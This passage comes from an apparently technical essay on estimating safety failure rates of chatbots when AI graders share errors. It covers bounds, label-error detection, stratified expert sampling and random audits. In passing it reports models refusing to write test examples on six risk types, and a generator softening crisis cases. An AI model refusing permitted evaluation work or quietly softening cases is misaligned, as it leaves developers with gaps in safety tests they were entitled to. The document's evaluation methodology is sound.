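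In the earlier panel, three graders each catch 80 of 100 unsafe responses. They all miss the same 15, and their other misses are independent. Suppose they also judge 400 safe responses and raise no false alarms. Their verdicts would look the same as if there were only 85 unsafe responses and each grader caught 80 of them. The Dawid–Skene method would therefore estimate a failure rate of 17% instead of the true 20%, and a sensitivity of 94% instead of 80%. It would fit the verdicts perfectly, so no statistical check on them could reveal the mistake.

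Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the stronger result that if the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with every failure rate from 0% to 100%. This is because the models' answers could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that unsafe responses get at least as many flags as safe ones does not rule this out, since both could get the same number.

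What does help is outside evidence about the grader's accuracy, even if it supplies only minimum values. With a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity,

(measured rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ measured rate / minimum sensitivity.

In the severe stratum, where the grader flags 15% of cases, the true failure rate is between 12.4% and 25% if the grader's sensitivity is at least 60% and its specificity is at least 97%. If the developer can only show that sensitivity is at least 30%, the upper limit rises to 50%. These limits hold for any pattern of errors, but the minimum sensitivity and specificity must be true of the severe stratum, so setting them also requires expert labels from severe cases.

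The bounds can be narrower if the developer keeps each model's verdict instead of just the number of flags. In an example on toxic comments with three models, this roughly halved the range of possible rates, because a flag from a more accurate model is stronger evidence.

Mild shared errors may do only modest damage. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of a three-grader estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the dependence between the graders grew. When experts judged a random 10% of the responses, the average error stayed below one point at every level of dependence. An error of 3.4 points might be acceptable when measuring an agent that succeeds half the time, but it is larger than the difference between a chatbot that fails in 1% of crises and one that fails in 3%.

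### Finding wrong labels with a classifier

The methods so far estimate how many verdicts are wrong. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, also estimates which labels are wrong. It can be used on a test's answer key, where the labels give each case's severity.

The developer predicts the label of each case with a classifier trained on other labelled cases. The threshold for each label is the average probability the classifier gives that label among the cases that carry it. If cases labelled "severe" get an average probability of 70% for "severe", a case labelled "mild" with a probability of 85% for "severe" counts as a likely mistake. Counting the likely mistakes in each direction gives an estimate of how often severe cases are labelled "mild" and mild cases "severe". Experts can then reread the most suspicious cases.

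The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, not the text. If a labelling model marked a random 10% of emergencies as mild, the classifier would learn to recognise emergencies from the other 90% and could pick out most of the errors. But if the model always labels conversations like the widower's "mild", the classifier has no correctly labelled example of one. It learns that giving away a dog and asking about bank papers are signs of a mild case, and it confirms the wrong label with high confidence.

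More data of the same kind cannot show whether the labels are right. Conversations about errands may all be harmless and correctly labelled, or some may be emergencies that the labelling model always gets wrong. Both explanations predict exactly the same texts and labels, so no algorithm can tell which is true without further assumptions, but an expert can by reading a few of the conversations.

### Spending a limited number of expert labels

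Expert labels are scarce, and random sampling uses them inefficiently. If 50 of 1,000 cases are severe, a random 5% sample (50 cases) will include 2.5 severe cases on average, and there is about a 7% chance that it includes none.

Finding no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

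| Cases checked without finding an error | Error rate still possible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 cases therefore means the overall error rate could still be as high as about 6%. In the severe stratum, where only two or three of those cases were checked, it could be well over half. If the test has only 50 severe cases, it makes sense to have experts read all of them, which takes no more labels than the sample did and settles the answer key for those cases.

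Measuring the grader's sensitivity requires more expert reading, because only unsafe responses count toward it. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within 10 points, a developer needs about 92 unsafe severe responses. If 21% of severe responses are unsafe, experts have to read about 440 to find them. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find the best balance of safe and unsafe responses for calibration, but nobody knows which responses are unsafe until an expert has read them.

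Oversampling puts more of the labels where they are needed. Suppose a test has 10,000 responses, 500 of them severe, and experts can read 500. A proportional sample contains 475 mild responses and 25 severe ones. The developer can instead take 250 of each. Experts judge 5 of the 250 mild responses and 75 of the 250 severe ones unsafe. The raw rate in this sample, 80 of 500 or 16%, is far too high for the whole test because severe cases are overrepresented. To correct that, each response counts as many times as the number of responses it stands for. A mild one stands for 9,500 / 250 = 38 and a severe one for 500 / 250 = 2, so the estimated number of unsafe responses is

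5 × 38 + 75 × 2 = 340, or 3.4%.

The margin of error for the severe stratum falls from about ±18 points with the proportional sample to ±6 points. The margin for the overall rate grows only from about ±1.5 to ±1.7 points.

Statisticians often use Neyman allocation, which assigns labels in proportion to each stratum's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. Here it would assign 73 of the 500 labels to severe responses. This is the best allocation for estimating the overall rate, but a developer who mainly wants to know about severe failures needs more than 73 labels on severe responses. The choice of allocation may hardly matter for the overall rate. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, uniform sampling gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation did.

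### Random audits of the grader

Developers can combine oversampling with the grader's verdicts. Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit, in which every response has a known chance of going to an expert. The developer starts with a prediction for each response, such as the grader's verdict. For audited responses, the developer adds

(expert verdict − prediction) / probability of an audit,

and then averages over all responses. If unflagged severe responses have a 10% chance of an audit, every missed failure that an expert finds there counts as ten. The estimate is correct on average even if the grader is terrible, because it relies on the audit probabilities, which the developer sets, and not on assumptions about the grader's errors. A poor grader only makes it less precise.

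Every group of responses must have a nonzero probability of being audited. If experts read only flagged responses, they cannot correct for failures the grader passed, and the same gap hides missed crises in real traffic. If the probability is very small, a single discovery can dominate the estimate, since one missed failure found at a 1% audit probability counts as a hundred.

An audit can also need far fewer labels than separate corrections for many kinds of case. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the runs fell in a group with at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% did. The average error of the group-by-group correction fell from 18.8 percentage points with 600 labels to 7.7 with 4,800. A random audit of 12% of the runs kept the error at about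 2 points. So a developer who suspects that the grader's accuracy depends on severity, disclosure and topic does not need to model all three to estimate the overall rate. Estimating a rate for each combination would still require enough audited responses from that combination.

Audits can mislead if the developer watches the results and stops when they look good. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits of up to 3,000 responses, calculating a new 95% interval after each one. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the simulations. They propose another kind of interval that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. It contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of the simulations, but was wider.

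Counting near-copies as separate cases is also a mistake. In another simulation, eight equally good systems took 400 tasks from 40 software projects, and results on tasks from the same project tended to be similar. An analysis that treated all 400 tasks as independent wrongly found a difference between systems 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% when it treated each project as one unit. The 16 variants of each scenario in the ChatGPT Health study have the same problem, and so would 20 crisis conversations generated from one persona. Reading more variants of one suicidal user's conversation gives little information about how well the grader handles other users.

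Reweighting can also help when the rare event is in the target's answers rather than in the cases. A chatbot may answer the same message safely 9,999 times and dangerously once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate such rates without generating huge numbers of answers. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers much more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers acknowledge that a model grader still labels which answers are harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimate. Those mistakes could matter a great deal, since a false alarm on an answer that the original model gives often would get a large weight.

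### What no estimator can repair

Reweighting can make a rare kind of case count for more, but it can't correct for a kind that is missing from the test. The models that refused to write examples of six types of risk for *YouthSafe* left no responses on those types to grade, audit or reweight. Suppose a test omits a kind of crisis that makes up 20% of real ones, and the target fails in 21% of the rest. Its failure rate over all crises could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. Even calculating this range requires knowing the 20% share, and detectors may well miss the same crises in real traffic.

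Statistical correction can't fix softened cases either. If the generator turned the widower's story into one about a flat that does not allow dogs, the grader would pass the target's friendly note and an expert would agree. Every method in this section would then estimate the failure rate on softened cases, perhaps very precisely, but the developer would publish it as the failure rate in crises.

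Statistical correction does not resolve disagreement among experts. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have a fixed rule for settling their differences, and the other corrections also need a single expert verdict for each response. In the earlier example of three clinicians, the failure rate ranged from 10% to 30% depending on the rule for combining their verdicts. A developer can correct the grader against each rule, and each result can be right for its rule. Collecting more labels would only give the developer a more precise estimate of the gap between the results.
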